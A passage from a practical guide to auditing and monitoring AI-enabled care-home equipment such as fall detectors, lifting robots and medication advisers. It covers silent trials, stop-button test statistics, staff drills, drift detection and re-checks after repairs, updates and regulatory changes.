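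Having several illnesses at once matters more for the medication adviser. It might suggest an anti-inflammatory painkiller for a resident's arthritis, although the drug can damage her already weak kidneys. To test for this, a pharmacist could write down her own recommendations for each resident before seeing the software's, then compare the two separately for residents over 90, those with dementia and those with five or more conditions. She should review residents who belong to all three groups one by one. A home with 40 residents can include everybody, which takes longer but avoids arguments about sampling.

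The auditor should grade each disagreement by the harm it could do. Nine harmless differences about vitamin tablets matter less than one wrong dose of insulin, though a simple percentage would count them as nine times as many errors.

### Running the system without letting it influence care

In a silent trial, the AI processes residents' data in real time, but staff don't see its output. Afterwards the auditor compares that output with what happened. This tests the software on the home's own data and routines, and a wrong recommendation can't hurt anyone.

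Silent trials suit medication advisers and deterioration scores well. The evaluation of the US sepsis model was similar but used old records, and by then many hospitals were already using the model. During a silent trial, somebody outside the care team should still check the output daily, with authority to alert staff to any immediate danger they have overlooked.

A fall detector is harder to run silently, because nobody should ignore an alert that a resident is on the floor. It makes more sense to let the alerts sound while staff continue all their usual rounds. This makes the comparison less clean, but the resident gets help. She also has to agree to the trial, since the sensor is already recording her.

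The audit will undercount the falls the detector misses if staff miss them too, for instance when a resident gets back into bed and forgets that she fell. The detector will then look more sensitive than it is. Checking for new bruises each morning, as after a suspension, would catch some of these falls.

For a lifting robot, which has no silent mode, the nearest equivalent is to test it with mannequins and then volunteers while residents continue to transfer by the old method.

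A live pilot may prove little if the audit starts late, as happened in Cornwall. Nine care homes joined the pilot in 2024 and seven completed the installation, each using one of four products. The evaluators compared the seven with other care homes in the county, using ambulance records that covered 183 homes from April 2021 to December 2024. Falls and ambulance call-outs decreased in the pilot homes, but they were already decreasing across Cornwall, and the ambulance service was also resolving more cases by telephone. The evaluators concluded that any direct effect of the technology was modest at best.

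Staff in some of the homes reported timely, informative alerts, particularly from a ceiling-mounted system. In other homes, false alerts and missed falls eroded staff trust. The evaluation began only after the homes were using the products, and usually one person from each home gave feedback. Cornwall Council reports a recommendation that checks of connectivity, building features and sources of interference be mandatory before installation.

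Three of the pilot homes had a single fall each while the technology was running, and one had none. Counts this small vary a great deal by chance. A home that normally had three falls in a period of that length would still have none about one time in 20, and exactly one about three times in 20.

The same caution applies to stories from individual homes. In Health Innovation Network South London's *Exploring the use of technology to detect and prevent falls* (2025), one provider described a resident who fell 17 times in a month, then stopped falling after staff put a sensor on her walker and encouraged her to use it. The encouragement may explain much of the improvement. A month with 17 falls is also likely to be followed by one with fewer, even if nothing about her care changes.

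### Sixty stops without a failure

A stop button that works 60 times in a row seems reliable. The auditor can ask how high the true failure rate, *p*, could be and still leave a 5% chance of 60 clean tests:

*(1 − p)<sup>60</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/60</sup> = 0.049*

The home can therefore be 95% confident only that the button fails on fewer than about one press in 20. When no test has failed, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests.

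| Tests without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

No home will press a stop button 2,995 times, and doing so might wear it out, so the evidence that it rarely fails has to come from the manufacturer's design and laboratory tests. On-site tests are better at finding installation faults, such as a loose cable, a handset paired with the wrong robot or a button that a worker can't reach from the far side of the bed.

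The 60 tests should therefore vary. Pressing one button 60 times with a full battery would miss all three of those faults. The auditor should use every button, with the device empty and loaded, the battery full and low, and the AI computer on and off. Even if 15 tests under one of these conditions all succeed, the failure rate for that condition could still be as high as 18%, so the most dangerous conditions deserve the most tests. If a single press fails, the home should stop and find the cause rather than record a success rate of 98% and carry on.

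Software needs the same testing. A nurse rejects a recommendation, and the auditor checks that the prescription hasn't changed. The shift leader suspends the fall detector with the login she actually has at night, and the auditor confirms that every phone and screen shows it as off. Someone then silences an alarm and checks that it comes back on when it should. Each test often takes only a few minutes, and the first attempt will reveal a missing password.

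### A drill on the night shift

Tests of the emergency stop button do not cover the person who has to press it. University of York's *Validation of safety requirements* recommends simulation and interviews as one way to check requirements for human control. In its example of an AI-controlled infusion pump in intensive care, feedback from staff on a prototype can show whether they stay in charge, understand what the pump is doing and can take over when it fails.

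A care home can test a transfer robot and its bedroom detectors in a drill at two in the morning, with the usual night staff and at least one agency worker. Extra workers look after the residents, none of whom take part. The robot lifts a mannequin as heavy as its maximum permitted load, and a volunteer plays a resident with dementia. A tester times each part and can halt the drill.

The limits below are invented, and a home should derive its own from its hazard list and written override requirements.

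| Part of the drill | What happens | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded device | The robot lifts the mannequin, and the tester signals danger | Carer presses the stop within three seconds, keeping one hand on the mannequin, which sinks no more than 2 cm | She has to let go to reach the button, or the arms drop |
| Way down | The robot stays off | One carer lowers the mannequin onto the bed within three minutes | She needs a tool, a code or a phone call |
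| Network failure | The tester disconnects the Wi-Fi during another lift | The stop still works, staff learn within five minutes that the detectors are off, and rounds start within ten | The stop fails, or nobody notices the silent detectors |
| Resident who resists | The volunteer, held just above the mattress, pushes at the robot's arms and shouts | Carer halts the robot at once, lowers the volunteer and doesn't try again | She finishes the transfer, or asks a manager before stopping |

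The last part tests the home's habits as much as the machine. A carer who has 12 more residents to see may say "nearly done" and continue. If several workers do that, the home has a problem that a better button won't solve.

Everyone involved should agree on the criteria in writing before the drill. Otherwise a carer who takes five minutes to lower the mannequin may pass because the tester thought she coped well. If staff fail, a second attempt should count only after the home has found and corrected the reason, and staff should then repeat the whole drill. Without this rule, staff who fail a drill half the time would have an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

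Even if all eight night workers pass, the failure rate could still be 31%, as the table of stop tests shows. The drill can reveal a serious weakness, but it can't prove that the next emergency will go well. Talking to the workers afterwards helps, because one who pressed the right button by luck will often say so.

### Start, restrict or refuse

At the end of the audit, the registered manager or clinical lead signs a short document that records the software version, the test results, the remaining hazards and who is responsible for each, and one of three decisions. A nurse, pharmacist or engineer who understands the risks should be able to block the system from going into use. The person who championed the purchase should not be the only one to sign.

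"Restrict" is likely to be the most useful answer if the restriction is specific. If the lifting robot's stop works every time but a lone carer can't lower the mannequin within three minutes, the home could allow the robot only by day, with two trained workers in the room. If a detector misses half the falls by the oldest residents with dementia, staff could keep making their rounds for those residents and use the detector for the others. The home should refuse a medication adviser that receives old prescription lists until the supplier fixes the connection.

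York's guidance also advises introducing AI gradually, starting in low-risk areas. A home could begin with the residents who can most easily call for help, but the results won't show how the system performs for those who can't, so each extension to a new group needs its own evidence. The document should give every restriction an end date, after which use stops unless someone signs again, because people tend to stop following temporary limits that nobody reviews.

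Published accounts seldom describe a home refusing a system after a failed safety test. Cornwall Council does not say why two of the nine homes did not complete installation. In London, a health official reported that many homes stopped using fall technology when pilot funding ended because they couldn't afford the running costs. Withdrawing a system can endanger residents if the home has cut its night checks. The signed decision should therefore state the running costs and how the home would restore those checks if it stopped using the system.

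### What a small home can share

A full audit is a heavy burden for a home with 20 beds. In an invented example, reading the evidence might take 16 hours, drafting a general hazard list 8, and designing and analysing the accuracy test 30. Checking the rooms, staging 20 falls, testing the stops and running the drill might take another 40. The total is 94 hours, or £2,350 at £25 an hour, excluding any fee for an outside clinical safety officer.

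If ten homes buy the same detector, they can share the first 54 hours of work, so each spends about 45 hours instead of 94. Pooling their ten tests of 20 falls also narrows the range around a 90% result from 70–97% to 85–93%. But the combined figure could hide poor performance at one home, so each home should also check its own results.

Care homes want this kind of help. Providers at the London meeting asked for an independent analysis of suppliers' claims and for contact with other homes trying the same products. In LSE's *Recommendations for implementing digital social care records* (2025), providers who lacked the capacity and knowledge to choose a record system said they had regretted their purchase and switched supplier. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments for the NHS, is developing evidence standards for care technology, which the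 Department of Health and Social Care expects in spring 2027. The standards should make suppliers' evidence easier to compare, but homes that buy before then will have to rely on their own questions.

An outside auditor brings expertise and, if the supplier isn't paying, has less reason to defend the decision to buy the system. But an auditor who visits only during the day won't learn whether night staff can reach the emergency stop button. Homes should share the work of reading and statistical analysis, but each should run its own stop tests and drill.

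The invented audit costs little more than a twentieth of what one London provider with about 30 beds paid for remote monitoring. The provider estimated that the system could save £43,000 a year by reducing one-to-one care at night, which would almost cover what it paid. Providers also told Health Innovation Network South London that suppliers often raise running costs by a set amount each year, such as 6%. At that rate, the bill would be a third higher after five years.

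The £43,000 saving comes from having fewer workers awake at night, but night workers are the people who would respond when the system fails. A home planning on that saving should run its drill with the reduced night staff. If they fail the drill, the home should keep the extra workers or refuse the system.

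## Recurring audits and monitoring during use

A decision to start using a system rests on a few days of tests. A wire inside the stop button can break a month later without anyone noticing, and a detector that suited last year's residents may miss falls among this year's frailer ones. A home therefore needs fixed dates for testing again, and limits that tell it when to take the system out of use. (Repairs and updates call for extra checks of their own.)

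### A calendar for one home

This calendar is for a home with a powered lift, bedroom fall detectors and a medication adviser. Checking the lift before each use and every six months follows existing British and Irish practice, while the other entries are suggestions.

| When | What to check | Who checks | Result that takes it out of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each use | Lift: sling, battery, stop button, manual lowering. Detector: online at the start of the shift | Care worker | Torn sling; stop or lowering device that fails; detector offline |
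| Continuously | Each sensor's signal and self-test; number of alerts and recommendations; the lift's force and speed | Software, which alerts the shift leader and supplier | Lost signal; failed self-test; no output when there should be some |
| Monthly | Every stop button; staged falls in a few bedrooms; override log; a sample of recommendations that staff accepted | Manager or named deputy; pharmacist for the sample | One failed stop; two missed falls in the same room; more harmful recommendations than the home's limit |
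| Every six months | Lift and slings, including a stop under full load; results by age and frailty | Independent examiner; lead nurse for the results | Dangerous defect; detection below the home's minimum for a group, which ends use for that group |
| Yearly | Night drill; a fresh round of the accuracy tests from the first audit | Manager, with someone from outside the home | Failed drill or test, until the home corrects the cause |

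HCPA, a care providers' association in Hertfordshire, England, recommends testing the emergency stop and the manual lowering mechanism before each use of a lift. If this takes half a minute each time, the checks for 60 transfers a day would take 30 minutes of staff time. Staff can easily skip the check on a busy night, and a tick on a form doesn't show that anyone pressed the button. If the lift records each press, the manager can compare its log with the forms once a month.

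### What the lifting examination covers and misses

Britain and Ireland already have a recurring audit for hoists. In Britain, a competent person must thoroughly examine equipment used to lift people at work, and its slings, at least every six months or under a written scheme, according to HSE's *How the Lifting Operations and Lifting Equipment Regulations apply to health*. The requirement covers mobile and ceiling hoists, standing aids, bath lifts and stairlifts. The Health and Safety Authority's *Guidance on Safety with Patient Hoists and Slings* gives the same six-month interval for Ireland.

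The examiner needs enough knowledge to find defects and judge how serious they are. The examiner should not generally be the person who maintains the hoist, because that person would be assessing their own work. The examiner writes a report, tells the employer about any dangerous defect and, in Britain, sends a copy of the report to the enforcing authority if there is an existing or imminent risk of serious injury. An Irish examiner who advises stopping use immediately must notify the Health and Safety Authority within 20 days. The home has to label the hoist "do not use" and should keep it apart from the working ones, so that an agency worker on a night shift does not use it by mistake.

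However, the British rules apply only to equipment whose main function is lifting or lowering. HSE excludes profiling beds, riser recliner chairs and active mattresses, though employers must still maintain them. A bed that turns its occupant would probably fall outside the six-monthly rule too, and so might a platform that slides patients sideways.

The examination also concentrates on wear and damage. The Irish report form has spaces for the serial number, safe working load, tests and defects, but none for the software version or stopping distance. A lift with sound straps and brakes could pass even though its camera no longer detects an arm caught on the bed rail. A care home could ask the examiner to list the software in the form's space for parts they could not reach, so that nobody assumes the report covers it.

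It would be better to have the manufacturer's engineer come on the same day as the examiner. While the examiner has the lift loaded with a test weight, the engineer can trigger the protective stop, measure the stopping distance and check the software version.

### How the test interval changes the risk

A broken stop button can look exactly like a working one. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the chance of a hidden failure in a safety control grows until somebody finds and repairs the failure. Operating the control on purpose to find such failures is called a proof test.

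Suppose a control has λ hidden failures a year and staff test it every *T* years. They can expect λ*T* failures between one test and the next. A failure can happen at any point in that interval, so on average it lasts for half of it, *T*/2, before the test finds it. The share of time for which the control is broken, *U*, is therefore:

*U = (λT × T/2) / T = λT/2*

HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* uses the same formula, which assumes that failures are rare and repairs are quick. Engineers call the result the average probability of failure on demand, but Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that it can also mean the average share of time that the system is not working.

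Suppose a group of care homes has 40 lifts, and each lift's emergency stop develops hidden failures at an invented rate of 0.1 a year. Across the group, staff need a stop in a real emergency eight times a year.

| Time between tests | Share of time broken | Average number broken among 40 | Emergency presses that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 5% | 2 | One every 2.5 years |
| Six months | 2.5% | 1 | One every 5 years |
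| One month | 0.4% | 0.17 | One every 30 years |
| One week | 0.1% | 0.04 | One every 130 years |

The group has about four failures a year whichever test interval it chooses, but more frequent tests shorten each failure. With six-monthly tests, one lift on average has a stop button that doesn't work at any given time. If a test takes five minutes, testing all 40 lifts monthly takes 40 hours a year, about 33 more than testing them every six months. The extra time seems worthwhile because it cuts failed emergency presses to a sixth.

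The calculation is too optimistic if the test misses some kinds of failure. In an HSE example, operators can fully test an industrial valve only every four years. Adding a partial test every three months cuts the valve's unavailability from 3.2% to 1.5%, but even hourly partial tests could not bring it below 1.4%.

A lift has the same problem. Suppose 0.06 of its 0.1 failures a year are in the button and wiring, which a press reveals, and 0.04 are in the brakes, which need a test under full load. With monthly presses and a yearly load test, unavailability is:

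*(0.06 × 1/12)/2 + (0.04 × 1)/2 = 0.0025 + 0.02 = 2.25%*

That is more than five times the 0.4% in the table. Testing the loaded lift every six months would reduce it to 1.25%, whereas pressing the button every day would hardly help.

HSE also limits the formula to controls needed no more than once a year. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) explains that engineers use the frequency of dangerous failures for controls needed more often. If a detector fails silently in the room of a resident who falls once a month, there is about a five in six chance that she will fall before the next six-monthly test finds the fault. Detectors therefore need to test themselves continuously. Staged falls are still necessary, because a self-test may not detect a wardrobe that someone has moved in front of the sensor.

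A home can check the failure rate against its own records. If a year of testing finds no failures among 40 lifts, the rate is probably below 0.075 failures per lift per year (three divided by 40). One failure in a single home is much weaker evidence of the rate, so the group should pool its homes' results.

### Detecting drift from a few falls

Drift is a change in an AI system's performance as residents, care practice, equipment or data change. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields. The review cautions that this figure doesn't predict how many medical tools will decline, but it is a good reason to check them for drift.

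A single home has too few falls to notice drift quickly. Suppose it has 60 falls a year and its detector normally misses one in ten, or 1.5 a quarter. The chance of exactly *k* misses in a quarter, when *m* is the expected number, follows the Poisson distribution:

*P(k) = e<sup>−m</sup> m<sup>k</sup> / k!*

If the home investigates whenever there are four or more misses in a quarter, a detector that is working properly will cause a needless investigation in about 7% of quarters. If the detector's miss rate doubles, the expected number of misses rises to three a quarter, but four or more will occur in only 35% of quarters, so the home would take more than eight months on average to notice.

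Ten similar homes that pool their results would expect 15 misses a quarter. With a limit of 22, they would investigate needlessly in about 5% of quarters and catch a doubling of the miss rate within the first quarter 95% of the time. The supplier is well placed to pool results, since it may serve hundreds of homes. As Shojaei and colleagues point out, the MDR requires manufacturers of medical devices to report significant increases in non-serious incidents, a duty the AI Act lacks. But a manufacturer can't count missed falls that homes never report to it, so the contract should require both sides to share their figures.

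A single home can track missed falls with a running tally called a CUSUM chart. Each month, the home adds the number of missed falls and subtracts 0.7, which lies between the expected rate of 0.5 a month and double that rate. The tally never goes below zero. If the misses over six months are 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 1, no month looks alarming, but the tally climbs to 2.8. The supplier can simulate how often a detector that is working properly would reach a given tally, and help the home choose a limit. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 study, lists several projects that use CUSUM charts on medical images, but only a few recent reports of monitoring in routine operation.

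Staff can also stage events to test the system. Ten staged falls a month would give the home 120 a year on top of its 60 real ones. Staged falls are easier to detect than real ones, but a drop from nine detected out of ten to six would still be worth investigating. For the medication adviser, a pharmacist can run the same 50 invented cases every month. If the answers change, the supplier may have updated the software without saying so. A language model's answers can also vary between runs, so the pharmacist should run each case several times at the start to see how much variation is normal.

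### Measures, and limits set in advance

As with the night drill, the home should write its limits down before it sees the results. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends both warning and stop thresholds. These invented ones are for the fall detector in a 40-bed home:

| Measure | Warning: investigate | Stop: begin rounds, then suspend |
|---|---|---|
| Missed falls | Four in a quarter | Six in a quarter |
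| False alarms | 50% above the monthly average for the previous year | Staff no longer reach residents within the home's time limit |
| Results by age and frailty | Detection in one group 10 points below the average | Detection below the minimum set in the first audit, for that group |
| Override log | Twice or half the usual number of entries | An override that did not take effect |

A detector that is working properly would reach six misses in fewer than one of every 200 quarters, so the stop limit would seldom interrupt care unnecessarily. The results by age and frailty need to come from several homes, since one home may have only two or three falls a year in its frailest group. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a 2026 review, also recommends that organisations monitor missing data and how long users take to respond.

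An empty override log can also be a warning. If staff normally stop a machine three times a month, a month without stops would happen by chance about one time in 20, and two in a row only about one time in 400. The log may have failed, or staff may have stopped using the machine.

Limits borrowed from large organisations can fail in a small home. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* suggests, as an example, an alert when the population stability index exceeds 0.25. The index compares the share of people in each category now with the share before:

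*PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)*

Suppose a 40-bed home had 12 residents under 80, 20 in their eighties and 8 aged 90 or over, and now has 6, 18 and 16 in those groups. The index is 0.248, which doesn't trigger an alert even though the oldest group has doubled. A manager who knows the residents would notice the change without calculating the index.

Missed events are the hardest to count because nobody receives an alert. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests having radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays that AI has called normal, since users report few of the problems they have with medical devices. A care home could similarly repeat the first audit's morning bruise checks in one randomly chosen week a month, including for residents whose detectors sent no alert.

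### When successful prevention looks like failure

Software that predicts falls is harder to monitor than software that detects them, because staff try to prevent the falls it predicts. Suppose it flags 100 of 1,000 residents. Without extra help, 40 of those 100 would fall, as would 10 of the 900 it does not flag. This means 40% of its flags are correct, and it identifies 80% of the residents who would fall. If staff then prevent half the falls in the flagged group, the measured figures drop to 20% and 67%, even though the software predicts as well as before. A home that switches off any software measured below a minimum accuracy might therefore switch off software that is helping staff prevent falls.

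When an alert leads to care that prevents a fall, the alert can look like a false alarm. In simulations, *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) found that this effect could make the share of correct alerts look about 65% lower than it was. The paper corrects for this by estimating how much the preventive care reduces the risk. The correction worked in the simulations, but it requires data on everything that affects both who gets the care and who falls, which few homes would have. Withholding predictions for randomly chosen residents would give a more reliable estimate, but could deny some of them help.

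A simpler measure is the fall rate among residents the software does not flag. In the example, it is 10 in 900, or 1.1%, with or without the prevention. Ansari and colleagues show that successful prevention does not distort this rate as long as the software influences staff only through its alerts. But staff may also check unflagged residents less often because they take the lack of an alert to mean low risk. The rate would then rise, and the home would have good reason to investigate.

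### What monitoring has found

The most detailed account of monitoring in practice comes from Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the clinic's radiology department monitors 17 algorithms it developed, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Software sends daily alerts about technical failures, the team reviews trends weekly, and each algorithm has a yearly review that includes its users' opinions.

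A weekly email listing how many times each algorithm had run showed that two had stopped receiving images. In one case, technologists had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the system no longer recognised it, and the team corrected the rule for identifying it. A change in the computer systems had caused the other problem, and the team retired that algorithm because an alternative was already in use. Before this monitoring began in 2024, radiologists often discovered such gaps themselves when results did not appear.

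The yearly review explained why an algorithm that outlines blood vessels in the head and neck was failing more and more often. The trend had been hard to spot because each report looked like an isolated case and the running average failure rate stayed below 5%. By comparing a year of failures, the team traced them to very large images and thin slices, often from a new type of scanner. When the algorithm failed, specialists needed a median of 44 minutes to prepare the images instead of 19.

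Mayo's monitoring found faults and prevented delays, but Cook and colleagues were reporting on their own department's work and did not measure whether it prevented injuries. The independent evaluation of the US sepsis model is stronger evidence that audits can uncover danger, because it found that the model missed two thirds of cases. A care home can copy the weekly count at almost no cost. If a detector that usually raises 40 alarms a night raises none, somebody should test it before the next night.

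### How many hospitals and care homes check

In 2024, 79% of US hospitals using predictive AI in their patient records said they monitored at least some of it after installation, according to ONC, the US government's health-technology office. Another 18% did not know whether they monitored it, and hardly any said they did not. Among the same hospitals, 82% said they had checked accuracy and 74% said they had checked for bias.

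Fewer hospitals check most or all of their models. In *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that 58.1% of hospitals monitored most or all of their models in 2024. The share that checked most or all models for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and the share that checked that many for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) included hospitals whose models run outside the patient record. In that wider group, 46.7% did all three checks on most or all models, and 32.6% did none of them on that scale.

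All three analyses use the same American Hospital Association survey, so they aren't independent evidence. About half of hospitals responded, usually through the person who knew most about their technology. The questions concerned the share of models checked, so a hospital that looks at one figure a year could give the same answer as Mayo. The American Hospital Association (2026) has included AI in its latest questionnaire, and the responses should show whether the improvement continued.

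Surveys of social care have mostly measured adoption. In early 2025, 43% of English care providers used monitoring equipment with sensors, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings from the 2025 adult social care provider technology survey* (2026). Birdie, which sells homecare software, surveyed 122 UK homecare providers in 2026 and found that 66% of those using AI had some formal policy on it, and 43% had a written one. These providers care for people in their own homes, and having a policy does not show that they test their AI. Contributors to the *Emerging AI Issues and Trends in Adult Social Care Insights Report* (2026), from the British social care charity SCIE, raised concerns about accuracy, bias, workforce skills and governance. Care homes probably don't check their AI more often than hospitals, which have specialist staff to do it.

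### ARC-2 and distance from a certified baseline

Eide and Holt propose replacing the periodic question of whether a robot passed its tests with a continuous measurement of how far it has moved from the condition in which it passed. Their framework, ARC-2, treats the certified baseline as a region *B* that contains every acceptable combination of measurements. If *S(t)* is the robot's state at time *t*, its distance from the baseline is:

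*Δ(t) = inf<sub>b∈B</sub> ‖S(t) − b‖*

Δ is the distance to the nearest acceptable state, and it is zero while the robot remains inside the region. Suppose the certificate requires a lift to stop in 0.3 to 0.7 seconds and allows up to four protective stops a week. A lift that takes 0.9 seconds and has three protective stops that week is outside the region by 0.2 seconds. If it has seven protective stops instead, it also exceeds that limit by three, but there is no obvious way to add three stops to 0.2 seconds. Eide and Holt acknowledge that they have not settled how to combine such measurements, and that in practice Δ is a set of indicators rather than one number. A home should keep a separate limit for each indicator.

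The framework tracks four kinds of change: in the AI model, in the skills the robot showed when certified, in its performance at work and in its surroundings. It treats changes in surroundings differently from the other three. If a home replaces hard floors with carpet or admits much frailer residents, the robot may work exactly as before, but the old tests no longer show that it is safe there. Restricting the robot would not supply the missing evidence, so it needs new tests or a revised description of where it may work.

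ARC-2 also matches the response to the signal. A collision stops the robot, while a slight decline across several measures leads only to closer monitoring or more supervision. ARC-2 uses the worst confirmed result instead of the average, because a good average can hide a dangerous failure. One bad score has no lasting effect until a second reading or other evidence confirms it. Waiting for confirmation is sensible for a noisy test of how well a robot recognises people, but a lift should be taken out of use immediately if its stop button fails once.

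Like the stopping sequence, the wider framework is untested, and Eide and Holt give no numerical limits for it. They work for Wybe Labs, a company that develops tools of this kind. The data requirements are also well beyond what a care home could manage, since one reading a second over five years comes to about 150 million entries for each kind of change. Eide and Holt do not settle how these duties should be divided between the manufacturer and the organisation using the robot.

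A home can still apply the idea with a single page on which the manager records, at the first audit, the software version, stopping distance, detection rate for each group, usual number of alarms, floor surfaces and mix of residents, with an acceptable range for each. Every six months, someone adds the current values beside them. The home can also adopt ARC-2's rule that a result outside its range restricts the device automatically, while better results can extend its use only after a person has reviewed them. This review is needed because a robot that has had no protective stops for three months may have improved, or its collision sensor may have stopped working.

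## Re-checking after repair, update or incident

An audit applies to a device as it was when tested. If an engineer replaces a lift's brakes in March, January's tests no longer show that it can hold a resident, and the next routine examination may be months away. The home needs a re-check, meaning tests that staff or engineers run after a change and before the device returns to use.

Repeating the whole audit each time is unrealistic. The invented audit of a fall detector took 94 hours, so repeating it after monthly software updates would take 1,128 hours a year, well over half of one worker's time. It makes more sense to test whatever the change could have affected, along with any stop, alarm or log that depends on it.

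### Matching the tests to the change

These are suggestions for the smallest set of tests that would be enough after each event:

| Event | What it may affect | Re-check |
|---|---|---|
| Repair to a lift's brakes, motor or frame | Holding and stopping | Examination by a competent person; electrical tests; stop and manual lowering under full load |
| New battery of the specified type | Power during a lift | Full-load lift, stop and lowering on a low charge |
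| New sensor | What the device detects, and where | Detector: staged falls in that room. Lift: protective stop triggered from each side |
| New firmware (built-in software) or model version | Anything the software controls or connects to | Version number; stored cases; every stop and override; settings compared with a saved list |
| Changed settings | Cases near the new limit | Stored cases on both sides of the limit; daily alarm counts for two weeks |
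| Move to another ward | Signal, floor, residents and staff | Staged falls or stopping distance there; results for similar residents; night drill with that ward's staff |
| Network change | Delivery of data and alarms | Test alarm from every device to every recipient; one deliberate disconnection |
| Incident | Unknown until someone finds the cause | The full return-to-use procedure |

Ireland already requires some of these checks for hoists. A competent person must examine a hoist after any repair or alteration that affects its safe operation, according to the Health and Safety Authority. Where safety depends on how the equipment is installed, someone must also inspect it after assembly at a new location. That would apply to a ceiling hoist moved to another bedroom.

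Updates need the widest re-check because they can alter things that nobody meant to change. A new version might restore the factory settings, for example, and remove the 20-minute limit on silencing an alarm. If neither the home nor the manufacturer can explain what a change affects, the home should repeat all the on-site tests from the first audit.

### What the electrical tests cover

IEC 62353 is the standard for testing medical electrical equipment in use and after repair. The 2014 edition covers a visual inspection, electrical measurements, a functional test, and a record and evaluation of the results. Measuring protective earth resistance shows whether a fault current could flow easily to the ground through the earth wire instead of through someone touching the metal frame. Another measurement is leakage current, the small current that escapes through or across the insulation even when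 nothing is broken. It must stay below set limits, particularly in parts that touch a patient.

How much to test after a repair depends on the extent of the work and the manufacturer's guidance, according to Luxembourg's standards body, ILNAS. Replacing a wheel on a hoist would normally require less electrical testing than replacing its power supply.

IEC 62353 does not set requirements for the repair itself, and passing its tests does not prove that a device still meets its design standard. If the engineer followed the manufacturer's instructions, the device still conforms to that standard. Otherwise, someone should assess its conformity before starting the electrical tests. A home that fits an unapproved battery to save money may therefore have to pay for a more difficult assessment. In some countries, an organisation that substantially modifies a device can count as its manufacturer.

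Very little about the AI can be checked with the electrical measurements. If an update makes a transfer robot miscalculate the distance to a wheelchair, its leakage current will probably be the same as before. If a medication adviser runs on the supplier's servers, the home's electrician has nothing to measure. The functional test for an AI device therefore needs to include checking the software version, running stored cases or staged events, trying every stop with the AI computer off, and confirming that the log has recorded the tests.

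### When somebody changes the network

A new Wi-Fi router can affect a fall detector even if the detector itself hasn't changed. IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard, requires manufacturers to warn buyers when a device connects to equipment outside the manufacturer's control. Under the 2005 edition, since amended, the manufacturer must explain that the connection could create previously unidentified risks, and that later changes to the network could create new ones and need further analysis. These changes include reconfiguring the network, connecting or disconnecting equipment, and updating or upgrading equipment already on it.

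Disconnecting equipment is the easiest of these to overlook. An IT contractor might remove an old computer from the office without knowing that it passes alarms from the bedrooms to the night carer's handset. Every detector would still show a green light, even though its alarms no longer reached the carer. An inexpensive label on shared equipment, naming someone to call before unplugging it, could help prevent this.

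The manufacturer must also specify what the device needs from the network and list the hazardous situations that could follow if the network fails to provide it. The home should ask for this list and use it to plan the re-check. IEC 60601-1 mentions missing, incorrect and wrongly timed data as possible causes of hazards. A single test alarm at noon may miss a delay that occurs when the network is busier. If residents stream television every evening, staff should repeat the test then and compare the delay with the one measured in the first audit.

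### Approval for updates that do not exist yet

In the United States, a manufacturer can get approval for some future updates along with the device itself by including a plan for them in its application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If the manufacturer follows the plan, it does not need a new application for each change.

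At a webinar in January 2025, FDA officials gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows the manufacturer to speed up detection as long as sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears) stay above set levels. A retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate can go straight to users. A version for a different dose of the imaging drug needs a new application because the plan does not include that change.

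*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The update plan required the new version to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity. Before release, the developers also had to show that it performed no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients.

Such plans are optional and still fairly uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. Manufacturers of the other devices can still make minor updates without asking the FDA, and can apply again for major ones.

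The EU has two tests for changes to medical AI. The MDR tests whether a change is "significant", and the AI Act tests whether it is a "substantial modification", which broadly means an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A change that meets either test can require a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets the rules. The MDCG guidance treats the tests as independent, so a manufacturer has to apply both.

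Changes that the manufacturer specified in advance, and that the original assessment covered, are not substantial modifications under the AI Act. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the MDCG guidance also says they should not count as changes to the certified device under the MDR. But that guidance is not binding. A proposal from December 2025 would write change control plans into the MDR itself, and Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, welcome this. They point out, however, that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee, which excludes much of what a continuously learning system might do. (One of the team works for Philips, which makes medical devices.)

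It is also still unclear what counts as a substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026) notes that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this. The answer could greatly affect manufacturers of older models, since a significant design change can end their exemption from the new duties, and some may put off a useful improvement to avoid that.

For a care home, the main limitation of all these rules is that they cover the product in general. An update can follow an approved plan and still work badly with the home's residents, network or medicine records.

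### Finding out that the model has changed

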